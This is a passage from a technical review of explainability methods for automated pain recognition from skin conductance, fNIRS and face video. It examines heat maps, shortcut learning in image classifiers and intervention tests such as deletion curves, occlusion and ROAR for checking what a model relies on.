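The burst may have had little to do with pain. BioVid's clips start one second after the heat reaches its peak, and the peak lasts four seconds, so the skin begins to cool about three seconds into the clip. A volunteer who moved after that might have been relaxing. The burst might also have been a late flinch that the model used, since a patch with a low attention weight can still contribute a lot to the prediction. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to erase the burst from the trace and run the model again.

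### Where skin conductance rises

For skin conductance, PainFormer's attention was mild where the response began and strongest near the curve's peak. Every recording has a peak, including one from a person at rest, so this pattern doesn't show whether the model detects what distinguishes painful curves.

Gouverneur, Li and colleagues give the best answer so far in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Pain Research* (2023). They trained models to tell strong heat pain from no pain using skin conductance alone, and tested each model on people left out of its training. They used BioVid and their own PainMonit dataset, which has ten-second clips from 52 people.

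One of their models was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort clips by testing hand-made features. A feature is important if testing it separates painful clips from painless ones. The forest measures how mixed a group is by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of clips that are painful. This is 0.25 for an even mix and 0 when all the clips have the same label. Suppose a tree tests whether conductance ended higher than it began, which splits 40 clips, half of them painful, into two groups of 20. If 16 of the rising clips and four of the falling ones are painful, each group scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The test has reduced the mixing by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and that amount counts toward the feature's importance.

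Gouverneur and colleagues then removed the least important feature, retrained the forest and repeated the process. Accuracy stayed stable for most removals and fell visibly once ten or fewer features remained. The best forest for BioVid used seven features and reached 83.74%, 0.8 points more than with the full set. The best for PainMonit used 19 and reached 93.26%, a gain of 2.0 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the number of features that gave the highest accuracy.

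The dominant feature was the time of the highest reading in BioVid and the difference between the first and last readings in PainMonit. When features overlap, a forest can assign most of the importance to one of them, so both results may reflect the same rise in conductance during painful clips.

To check how far such simple facts could go, the researchers wrote rules that need no training at all.

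| Method | PainMonit | BioVid |
|---|---|---|
| Pain if the last reading is higher than the first | 88.46% | 81.78% |
| Pain if the highest reading comes in the last 30% of the clip | 84.98% | 82.87% |
| Pain if the highest reading follows the lowest by over a quarter of the clip | 90.14% | 81.03% |
| Random forest with all features | 91.70% | 83.56% |
| Best deep network | 91.09% | 84.54% |
| Deep network using a picture of the series | 89.79% | 81.50% |

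A fourth rule added up all the changes from one reading to the next and answered "pain" if the total was positive. It scored exactly the same as the first rule, as it must, because the intermediate readings cancel out:

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₁

The best rule for BioVid was only 1.67 percentage points behind the best deep network, a difference of 58 of 3,480 clips. The researchers found the rules by trial and error on the same data, but a rule with one threshold can overfit only a little. Ricken and colleagues mention an earlier BioVid study in which three simple statistics of skin conductance worked about as well as a set of 22.

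The network that used pictures did worst of the trained models on both datasets. Its pictures were grids in which each pixel compares two moments of the recording, so they show a rise in the signal only indirectly. The direction of change may also explain why PainFormer did so much worse with power spectrograms of skin conductance than with waveforms. A rise and an equally steep fall contain the same power at each frequency, so a power spectrogram loses much of the information that Gouverneur and colleagues' rules depend on.

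They also made Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network that took the series of numbers directly. In one person's clips, the maps for "high pain" highlighted places where conductance was rising, and the maps for "no pain" highlighted places where it was falling. The researchers then did something that is rare in this field and measured the pattern over the whole PainMonit dataset. For each class, they divided the heat on rising stretches by the total heat:

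rising share = heat where the signal rises / (heat where it rises + heat where it does not)

The share of heat falling on rising stretches of the signal was above one half for "high pain" and below one half for "no pain". This is better evidence than a hand-picked example, but maps that ignored slope could produce some of the same difference, because the signal rises for more of the clip when there is pain. If the "high pain" maps were evenly bright within each clip but brighter overall in painful clips, most of their heat would still fall on rising stretches. Gouverneur and colleagues themselves call the method relatively naive.

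The mistakes of their random forest support the same conclusion without any map. Most groups of painless clips that it misclassified as painful contained a large rise, and the painful clips it missed were nearly flat, as one would expect if the model treated a rise as pain.

Gouverneur and colleagues suspected that accuracy on these datasets was close to a natural limit. PainFormer's 88.99% has since beaten their best BioVid result by more than four points, so the signal held more useful information. That information might be the steepness of the rise or its exact shape, but an attention map that is brightest near the peak doesn't show which.

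### Feature importance in pain localisation

Simple features outperformed deep networks on the harder task of locating pain. Kyprakis and colleagues used skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen to distinguish arm pain, hand pain and no pain. Extra Trees, a variant of the random forest that chooses its thresholds partly at random, used 115 hand-made features and reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three classes) of 0.539. The best deep network reached 0.465. The deep networks trained on only 1,476 clips of 4,000 numbers each, and the researchers think the networks risked learning patterns specific to the 41 people in the training set.

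Skin conductance received 37.9% of the total importance, the pulse 26.7%, breathing 16.7%, blood oxygen 14.5%, and correlations between signals the remaining 4.2%. Skin conductance supplied 28 of the 115 features, or 24%, so its features were more useful than average. The pulse supplied 27% of the features, almost exactly its share of the importance. Blood oxygen received 14.5% even though a model that used it alone had an F1 of 0.370, hardly better than guessing. A feature can receive some importance just by being available, because a deep tree will often have a split on it that happens to divide the training clips.

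No single feature dominated the way one did in Gouverneur and colleagues' forests. The highest-ranked feature, the strongest frequency in the skin-conductance signal, had 3.21% of the total importance. Kyprakis and colleagues conclude that the timing and rhythm of the body's response distinguish pain more reliably than its size. They may be right, but a ten-second clip can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 0.1 Hz apart, and stress-related fluctuations in skin conductance lie mostly between 0.08 and 0.24 Hz. The feature can therefore take only a few distinct values in that range, and may record little more than whether the trace rose once or wavered.

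When the researchers compared only arm pain with hand pain, heartbeat variability and the size of the conductance response became more important. The model's F1 on this task was 0.552, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Importance scores describe what a model relies on, so scores from a model that can barely do the task aren't a good guide to how the body responds to pain in different places.

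### The meaning of a conductance peak

Skin conductance is the strongest signal in most of these studies, but it is not specific to pain. Both are true because the sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands, and people can't suppress the response at will. A volunteer may keep a straight face during painful heat and still sweat. The response is also large, smooth and easy to measure, and it appears within seconds, so even a short clip can capture it.

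But sweat glands respond to arousal from any source. Gouverneur and colleagues point out that strong emotions or a demanding task can raise skin conductance, and they suspect that events unrelated to the experiment caused many of their false alarms. A hospital patient's conductance might rise when a surgeon walks in with test results, and a model that relies on that rise would wrongly detect pain. Some people's conductance barely changes in response to anything, so the same model would miss their pain.

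Even a perfectly faithful map would not settle whether a model relies on pain cues or shortcuts. If removing a rise in the signal always changed the answer from "pain" to "no pain", that would prove the model depends on the rise. It would not show that the rise is a response to pain rather than surprise or fear, because the curve can look the same in all three cases. The rise may still be a pain cue, since a cue can have other causes too.

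The maps and rules compared only the strongest pain with baseline. PainMonit also includes a painless stimulus, which the researchers added to study how the body reacts to any outside event. Applying the same rules to that stimulus would show how often skin conductance rises when a person feels something that doesn't hurt.

### Brain signals

In *A Lightweight Transformer for Pain Recognition from Brain Activity*, Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (2026) observe that heart and skin signals often reflect general stress or arousal. Partly to avoid this problem, they use fNIRS, which measures oxygen in the blood of the outer brain. Their best accuracy on AI4Pain's three grades was 47.18% when the model received the signal as a series of numbers and 52.31% when it received spectrograms. They caution that the spectrograms also gave the model more tokens, so the difference may not come entirely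 from the signal. The study compares accuracy and speed but doesn't test what the model relies on.

PainFormer's fNIRS map highlighted peaks and rapid changes in oxygen in the left, middle and right parts of the picture, which together cover most of it. Gkikas and colleagues think these changes are likely related to pain, and interpret the flatter, less highlighted stretches as the lower brain activity typical of mild pain or none. However, each clip has a single label, so a flat stretch within a painful clip has the same pain label as the rest of the clip.

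The peaks may not come from brain activity. The researchers did not filter the raw fNIRS signal, which also contains pulse, breathing and head movements. The light also passes through the scalp, so blood flow in the skin affects the reading. A map of one curve shows only a small part of what the model uses, because the model adds together the embeddings of 22 channels before it makes a prediction. Its accuracy on the test volunteers was 52.60%.

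*An Interpretable Transformer-Based Foundation Model for Cross-Procedural Skill Assessment* (2025), which uses fNIRS to judge people's skill at surgical tasks, shows how researchers could check an attention map of brain signals. Its map ranks the channels, each of which corresponds to a place on the head. The researchers removed groups of channels, measured the effect on the model's performance and concluded that the map had identified the most informative ones. Those channels were over the prefrontal cortex, the same region that AI4Pain records. If activity there also depends on how skilfully someone is working, a pain model that passed the same test might still be responding to concentration.

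## How reliably heat maps reveal a shortcut that is known to be there

Nobody knows for certain which features a published pain model relies on, so nobody can check whether its heat maps are right. In other fields, researchers can test heat maps in cases where they know what a good map should highlight. In these cases, they have either shown by other means that a model uses a shortcut or planted one in the training data.

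### Side markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the other 112,120 came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis.

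Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each collection. The maps highlighted the edges of the image too. Radiologists don't use the letters or the edges to look for COVID-19.

The maps alone would not have shown that the networks relied on shortcuts. The networks also lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then trained GANs to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones and vice versa, and the GANs often added or removed the side markers. The GANs also changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, so the X-rays contained genuine signs too. Finally, the researchers swapped side markers between X-rays. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of the disease, and swapping markers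 changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Without that comparison, the researchers could not have ruled out that the maps highlighted the markers just because they were bright letters on a dark background.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar shortcut in a classifier of everyday photographs. The classifier's LRP maps for "horse" were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

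These successes are a good reason to look at heat maps. But both shortcuts were visible marks, well away from the lungs or the horse, and easy to recognise as irrelevant. Researchers are also more likely to publish a striking map that exposed a shortcut than an ordinary one that missed it. To measure how often maps miss shortcuts, researchers need experiments in which they control what the model learns.

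### Planting a shortcut

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an easy example. A network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile", so its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. When the square was present, the brightest point was in that corner in 100% of Grad-CAM maps and 96% of simple gradient maps. When the square was absent, the brightest point was still there in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of gradient maps. Someone who didn't know about the square would then see a bright patch over nothing, much like the spots that vision transformers produce on empty background.

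In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks on a harder, more medical task, recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added one of three shortcuts to a share of the positive training images, ranging from none to all. The shortcuts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the picture. The test images contained the shortcut in the same proportion, so accuracy rose as the networks came to depend on it more.

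To score a map, the researchers took the most important 10% of its pixels and measured how much of the shortcut they covered. A random map would cover about 10% of it. The researchers used only images in which adding the shortcut had reversed the diagnosis, so they could be sure that the shortcut affected it. They also checked whether the map changed along with the diagnosis.

Two of the six methods, SHAP and Attri-Net, did well. SHAP divides the picture into segments and estimates each one's contribution by altering segments and measuring the change in the output. It was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines, probably because a single segment can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and makes its diagnosis from those maps. Only Attri-Net showed the lines in a form that people could interpret. Grad-CAM and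 another gradient-based method, guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained a shortcut.

SHAP's success is encouraging because the method works with an ordinary trained network. However, Sun and colleagues knew where the shortcut was and could measure the map there. A researcher checking a pain model for the first time doesn't know where a shortcut would be.

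### Looking without knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this more realistic situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images, using hand X-rays for estimating a child's age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the shortcut's class, and as normal only if it moved less than 10%.

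The researchers tested four kinds of gradient-based saliency map. The maps highlighted the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about them and used images that contained them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the shortcut, because a developer may have no others. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods (1 means identical). They conclude that the maps gave no useful warning. Their guidelines class 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ between the networks. But a developer rarely has a normal network for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

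The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps, and telling people about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. Only one group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. These people were told about possible shortcuts and shown a different type of explanation, which tests whether a model responds to a concept named in advance.

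The maps therefore lowered people's confidence, but not enough for them to reject a bad model. The earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had a similar result. Its maps clearly emphasised a planted background, yet participants remained unsure whether the model was reliable.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's dependence on a shortcut, but in forms that people can't perceive. If so, statistics calculated over many maps could reveal shortcuts that people miss when they inspect a few examples.

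### Highlighting a mark that the model ignores

Heat maps can also highlight a shortcut that the network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the hospital tag. A good method should produce maps that match the ideal closely when the network uses the tag and poorly when it ignores the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
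|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On hand X-rays, the methods distinguished the two networks to some extent. On dogs, they barely did, and the plain gradient map matched the ideal better for the network that ignored the tag.

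The strongest recent evidence of this problem comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark alone would give the right answer 80% of the time. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, which made it useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

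The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. If heat maps show what a model has learned, these networks' maps should have highlighted the watermark much more than the other networks' maps did.

Clark and colleagues found that heat maps did not reliably show whether a watermark had been a useful clue in training. They tried five heat-map methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

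Some of the highlighting may have reflected a real effect of the watermark on the networks' output. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had one, so it must have affected their output. A network may also have to process a watermark to discount it and recognise the animal underneath. But the networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about the same on all three kinds of test image, and their maps highlighted it too. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether importance counted for or against a class, and they did not test attention maps or Grad-CAM, so the size of the effect could differ for those.

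The LRP map in the horse example therefore doesn't prove by itself that the classifier relied on the tag, because the map might also have highlighted a tag that the classifier ignored. The cutting and pasting showed that the classifier did rely on it.

In the same study, the methods assigned much less importance to watermarks when small numbers, rather than the usual large ones, represented bright pixels. This fits how integrated gradients can make warm skin stand out in thermal frames, where it is bright only because of a display choice. The study didn't cover attention weights like those in PainFormer's map.

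Researchers can also train a network to produce sensible maps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds, planted shortcuts, and rewarded networks for maps that highlighted the clothing. On average, this moved up to 14 percentage points more of the maps' importance onto the clothing, but it improved accuracy without the shortcut by 1.6 points at most. Training the networks on the clothing with the background removed improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. If researchers train a pain model to highlight the brow, its maps can't serve as independent evidence that it uses the brow.

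### A shortcut in the same place as the sign

The tag, the watermark and the white square each have their own location, so if a map highlights one of them, people can see that something may be wrong. Other shortcuts, such as brightness, contrast, texture and skin tone, occupy the same pixels as the feature the model is supposed to use. A brow, for example, has all of these as well as a shape.

A heat map gives each place a single number, so it can't show which property of that place the model used. Suppose one model's pain score is twice the tightening of the eyelids, and another's is twice the brightness of the skin around the eyes. In a frame where tightening and brightness are both 0.5, each model gives a score of 1 based entirely on the eye region, so a perfectly faithful map would be the same for both. If brightness drops to 0.1 and tightening stays the same, the scores become 1 and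 0.2, but the maps would still be identical if each is scaled to its own highest value.

Neither higher resolution nor a much better mapping method could separate expression from brightness around the eyes in PainFormer's thermal frame, because the eyelid and its brightness are in the same place.

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) shows both kinds of shortcut in medical images. Its chest X-ray networks did better on images with the lungs blanked out than on images that showed only the lungs. The networks were therefore using a shortcut that lay at least partly outside the lungs, which a good heat map could have revealed.

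Their networks for glaucoma, an eye disease, seemed to work as they should. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 for networks that received only the disc and 0.58 for those that received the rest of the image. But disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using it. They enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the healthy or only the diseased images. Even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC of the networks trained on discs to 1.0. This may partly reflect the outline of the mask rather than the disc itself. Still, the networks were clearly very sensitive to size, and a heat map centred on the disc would have looked medically correct.

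A colour cast is harder still to isolate. In one of Dembinsky and colleagues' datasets, the whole picture had a tint that usually corresponded to the type of clothing. Removing the background helped much less than it did with a coloured square in the corner, because the clothing kept its tint. Lighting poses the same problem in face video. If the lamps were brighter during the painful recordings, cropping the picture to the brow would leave the shortcut in place, and a map that highlighted the brow would look like evidence that the model had detected frowning.

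Some shortcuts have no single location. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, the networks were surprisingly accurate, although a knee contains no medical evidence of either habit. The researchers point to clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. For example, if people near one clinic eat fewer refried beans, anything that identifies the clinic will help predict whether a patient avoids them.

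The published saliency maps include an example from each clinic, and the highlighted areas vary from image to image. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the networks' accuracy as moderate and the maps as spurious. The shortcut was noticeable because the labels were absurd. If the same networks had been predicting arthritis, people would probably have mistaken a map that highlighted the joint for evidence of medical reasoning. Covering up the highlighted clue would not have solved the problem, because, according to Hill, quoted in InDepthNH, a model prevented from learning one clue will learn another that it had previously ignored.

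### Patterns across many maps

The best argument for heat maps is that researchers can easily make one for every test image, without collecting new data or suspecting a particular shortcut beforehand. A bright spot on a hospital tag or a patient's collar gives them something definite to investigate. Going through the maps by hand takes much more work, and *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have had to review large sets of them to find shortcuts.

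Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced this work by having a program sort maps into groups with similar patterns. For horses, it found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. For a second network, the program revealed that some "aeroplane" decisions depended on the padding added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. As with the tag, they confirmed it by changing the pictures, and different padding strongly affected the output.

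Other ways of combining maps also reveal patterns that single examples can hide. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency within each recognisable part of a picture and collects the results in a table. The method detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *Attri-Net* (2024) produces one summary picture for each disease. After its makers planted a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays of enlarged hearts, the tag was legible in that disease's summary.

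*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests for a suspected shortcut. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which 99.5% of the blond people were women. A second network learned the same task from more balanced data, and a third learned to recognise gender. The researchers divided the pictures into regions and ranked the regions by their typical importance to each network. From the rankings for the first network and the gender network, they removed whatever the balanced network's ranking could predict, then calculated the correlation between what remained. A high correlation suggests that the first network shares regions with the gender network beyond what recognising blond hair requires.

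The correlation was 0.96 with an ordinary convolutional network and a fine grid, and it fell as the researchers added blond men and dark-haired women to the training data. Comparing with a balanced network also helps with the problem Clark and colleagues found, because a tendency to highlight bright edges should affect both networks' maps and largely cancel out.

The researchers then reduced the influence of the suspect regions and increased the influence of the useful ones. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for the group that the network had classified worst. Shuffling the regions at random gave 21.1%, so the locations mattered. But in a similar experiment on chest X-rays, where the signs of a patient's sex seem to be spread widely, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with a second type of network it fell slightly. The method worked best when the shortcut was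 mainly in the lower face and the real evidence was in the hair.

Such comparisons require well-aligned images, labels for the suspected shortcut and reasonably faithful maps. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons can also miss a shortcut that affects only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) likewise objects to summarising a whole dataset at once, because shortcuts can vary in location or appear only in particular subsets.

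Pain researchers could meet many of these conditions, because they often crop and align faces. For AI4Pain, they could compare a pain model with a timing model trained to tell early recordings from late ones. The comparison would also use a balanced model, whose painless clips come from the rests between stimuli. If volunteers slump as the session goes on, the comparison might show that the pain and timing models both rely on the shoulders at the edge of the picture. It would be much less useful for detecting reliance on the warmth of the skin around the eyes, because a model that responds to warmth and one that responds to tightening eyelids would both rank that region first.

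## How to test whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

A model that responds to warm skin and one that responds to tightening eyelids can produce the same attention map, but they behave differently when the skin cools or the eyelids relax. Intervention tests use this difference. Researchers change part of the input or the model, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of these tests can show only that a region matters. To find out which property of the region matters, researchers have to change one property and keep the others fixed.

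### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the deletion and insertion tests described earlier their present form. Researchers remove or restore patches in order, from most to least highlighted, and record the predicted class's probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

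Here is a deletion test with invented numbers. A model gives a frame a 0.90 probability of pain. The frame has five equal patches, and removing each one lowers the probability by a fixed amount: 0.40 for the brow, 0.20 for the mouth, 0.10 for the eyes, and 0.05 each for the cheeks and the background. The attention map ranks the patches in that order. The patches can be removed in 120 orders, and the last column shows the average over all of them.

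| Patches removed | Probability, map's order | Probability, average random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.33** | **0.50** |

Each step covers a fifth of the picture, so the area under the map's curve is 0.2 times the sum of its average heights in each step, or 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.125) = 0.33. The map passes because this area is well below 0.50.

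The score of 0.33 is only meaningful when compared with the scores for random orders. If another model's output drops to 0.20 as soon as any patch is removed and to 0.10 after that, every order scores 0.20. That looks better than 0.33 but reveals nothing about the map. Pain models are prone to this because a two-class model must output a class even when the face has been removed. If that class is "no pain", the curve for a painful frame will fall whatever the map shows.

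Deletion scores can fail to separate saliency maps from a random order. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), four saliency maps for a network that classifies everyday photographs scored between 0.08 and 0.21 on deletion, and a random order scored 0.13. Insertion on a grey background separated them much better, with 0.30 to 0.92 for the maps and 0.13 for the random order.

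Passing both tests also doesn't confirm that a map highlights each region by the right amount. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that both tests use only the ranking of the scores. A map that scores the brow far above the rest of the face gets the same result as a nearly uniform map with the same ranking.

### Covering one region

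To test whether a particular region, such as the brow, drives the prediction, researchers can cover it, measure the drop in the pain score, and compare this with the drop from covering other regions of the same size. Suppose covering the brow lowers the score by 0.30, and only three of 99 randomly placed rectangles lower it by at least as much. If the brow were no more important than other regions, the probability of a result this extreme would be about (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%. Researchers would then repeat the comparison across many people, because a result from one face is weak evidence.

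The random regions must match the brow in shape as well as size. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, although they used no information about a model to choose either. Scattered pixels leave enough neighbours to reconstruct the bird. Removing a solid patch over the brow would therefore make the brow look important compared with removing an equal number of scattered pixels, even if the model relied on the brow no more than on other regions.

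Some control regions should cover parts of the face with as much detail as the brow, such as the nostrils, because covering a plain wall or smooth cheek hides very little. In a video, the cover has to follow the region through every frame, or the model can pick up the expression from frames where the region is uncovered.

A model may use a region even if covering it doesn't change the pain score. For example, a model might score the brow and the eyes separately and output the higher score. If both score 0.8, covering either one leaves the output at 0.8, and the output drops only when both are covered. Insertion would show that the model uses the brow, because showing the brow alone would give 0.8.

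### Covered faces are unlike the training faces

The main objection to all these tests is that no training image had a grey rectangle where the brow should be. If the prediction changes, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to an image unlike those it was trained on.

Blacking out parts of an image can itself distort a model's prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and a standard convolutional network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of patches. They then removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. The network's own explanations did no better than another network's explanations or random ones. On faces, a filled patch could even imitate a sign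 of pain, because a dark oval over the lips looks rather like an open mouth.

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of tokens, so researchers can remove a region by dropping its tokens, without leaving a hole. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept its original prediction far longer than a convolutional network did as more regions were removed, and its explanations clearly outperformed random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast between the two kinds of network.

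This solution is hard to use with PainFormer because its early layers apply a Fourier transform to the complete grid of tokens, which can't have gaps. But its encoder may handle covered faces better than most, because Gkikas and colleagues masked random squares of the images during its earlier training. The Embedding-Mixer, which makes the pain prediction, was trained differently. Its training sometimes set 10% to 20% of the encoder's output values to zero, which doesn't change those values in the same way as covering the brow in the image.

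When a model has to keep every token, the test result depends on what replaces the removed patches. Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches from breast scans. For each one, the table gives the deletion score for a random order and for the best saliency map.

| How they removed a patch | Random order | Best map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far outside the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
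| White, far outside the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Excluding it from the attention calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Filling the patches with a dark value that already occurs in the scan was enough to close most of the gap. Which method did better also depended on the filling. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM was ahead with white patches and with the darkest value, and they tied in the last row.

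Researchers can also fill the region with realistic content, and pain datasets are unusually well suited to this because they contain painless frames of the same face. For example, researchers could replace a furrowed brow with that person's relaxed brow from a few seconds earlier, after aligning the two frames. The result would look much more like a training image than a face with a grey patch does. However, a relaxed brow is itself evidence of "no pain", so a fall in the score would show the effect of swapping one expression for another, which is larger than the effect of removing information about the brow. The seam around the patch could also disturb the model. Researchers could measure that disturbance by pasting in a brow from another painful frame of the same person.

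Covering a highlighted region can change the prediction just because the patch makes the image look unnatural. The simplest control is to cover matched random regions as well, since this makes the image look similarly unnatural and the comparison removes most of that effect. The control stops helping when every patch destroys the prediction, as the black patches nearly did in Poolpol and colleagues' test.

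### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

Another approach is to train a model on covered images so that they are familiar to it. In a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new model from scratch, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels carry information about the label.

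Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), after testing how much removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy. Their network classified 76.68% of everyday photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

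In this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy copies of a map, clearly beat random choice.

ROAR requires many training runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every map and level of removal. With five levels and leave-one-subject-out testing on BioVid's 87 subjects, one kind of map would need 5 × 5 × 87 = 2,175 training runs, and the random control would need another 2,175. The repeats would also need different random starting values, which Gkikas and colleagues kept fixed in their experiments.

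Retraining has a bigger drawback for anyone checking a particular pain model, because it produces a different model, as it did in the experiment on cats' faces. If the brow is missing from all the training images, the retrained model will learn to use the eyes, and accuracy may hardly change even if the original model depended on the brow.

The holes themselves can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express the problem in terms of mutual information. C is the class, M is the pattern of holes and x′ is the picture after removal and filling:

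I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the pattern of holes. The third cancels the second if the holes are hard to detect, but it is zero if they are clearly visible. If a map highlights the lower face in pain frames and the forehead in painless ones, roughly the pattern Sankoh and colleagues described, a new model trained after ROAR's masking could recognise pain just by checking which end of the face is grey. Its accuracy would stay high and the map would fail the test, possibly undeservedly.

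Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, fills each hole using the surrounding pixels and adds a little noise, which makes the pattern of holes harder to detect. It also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

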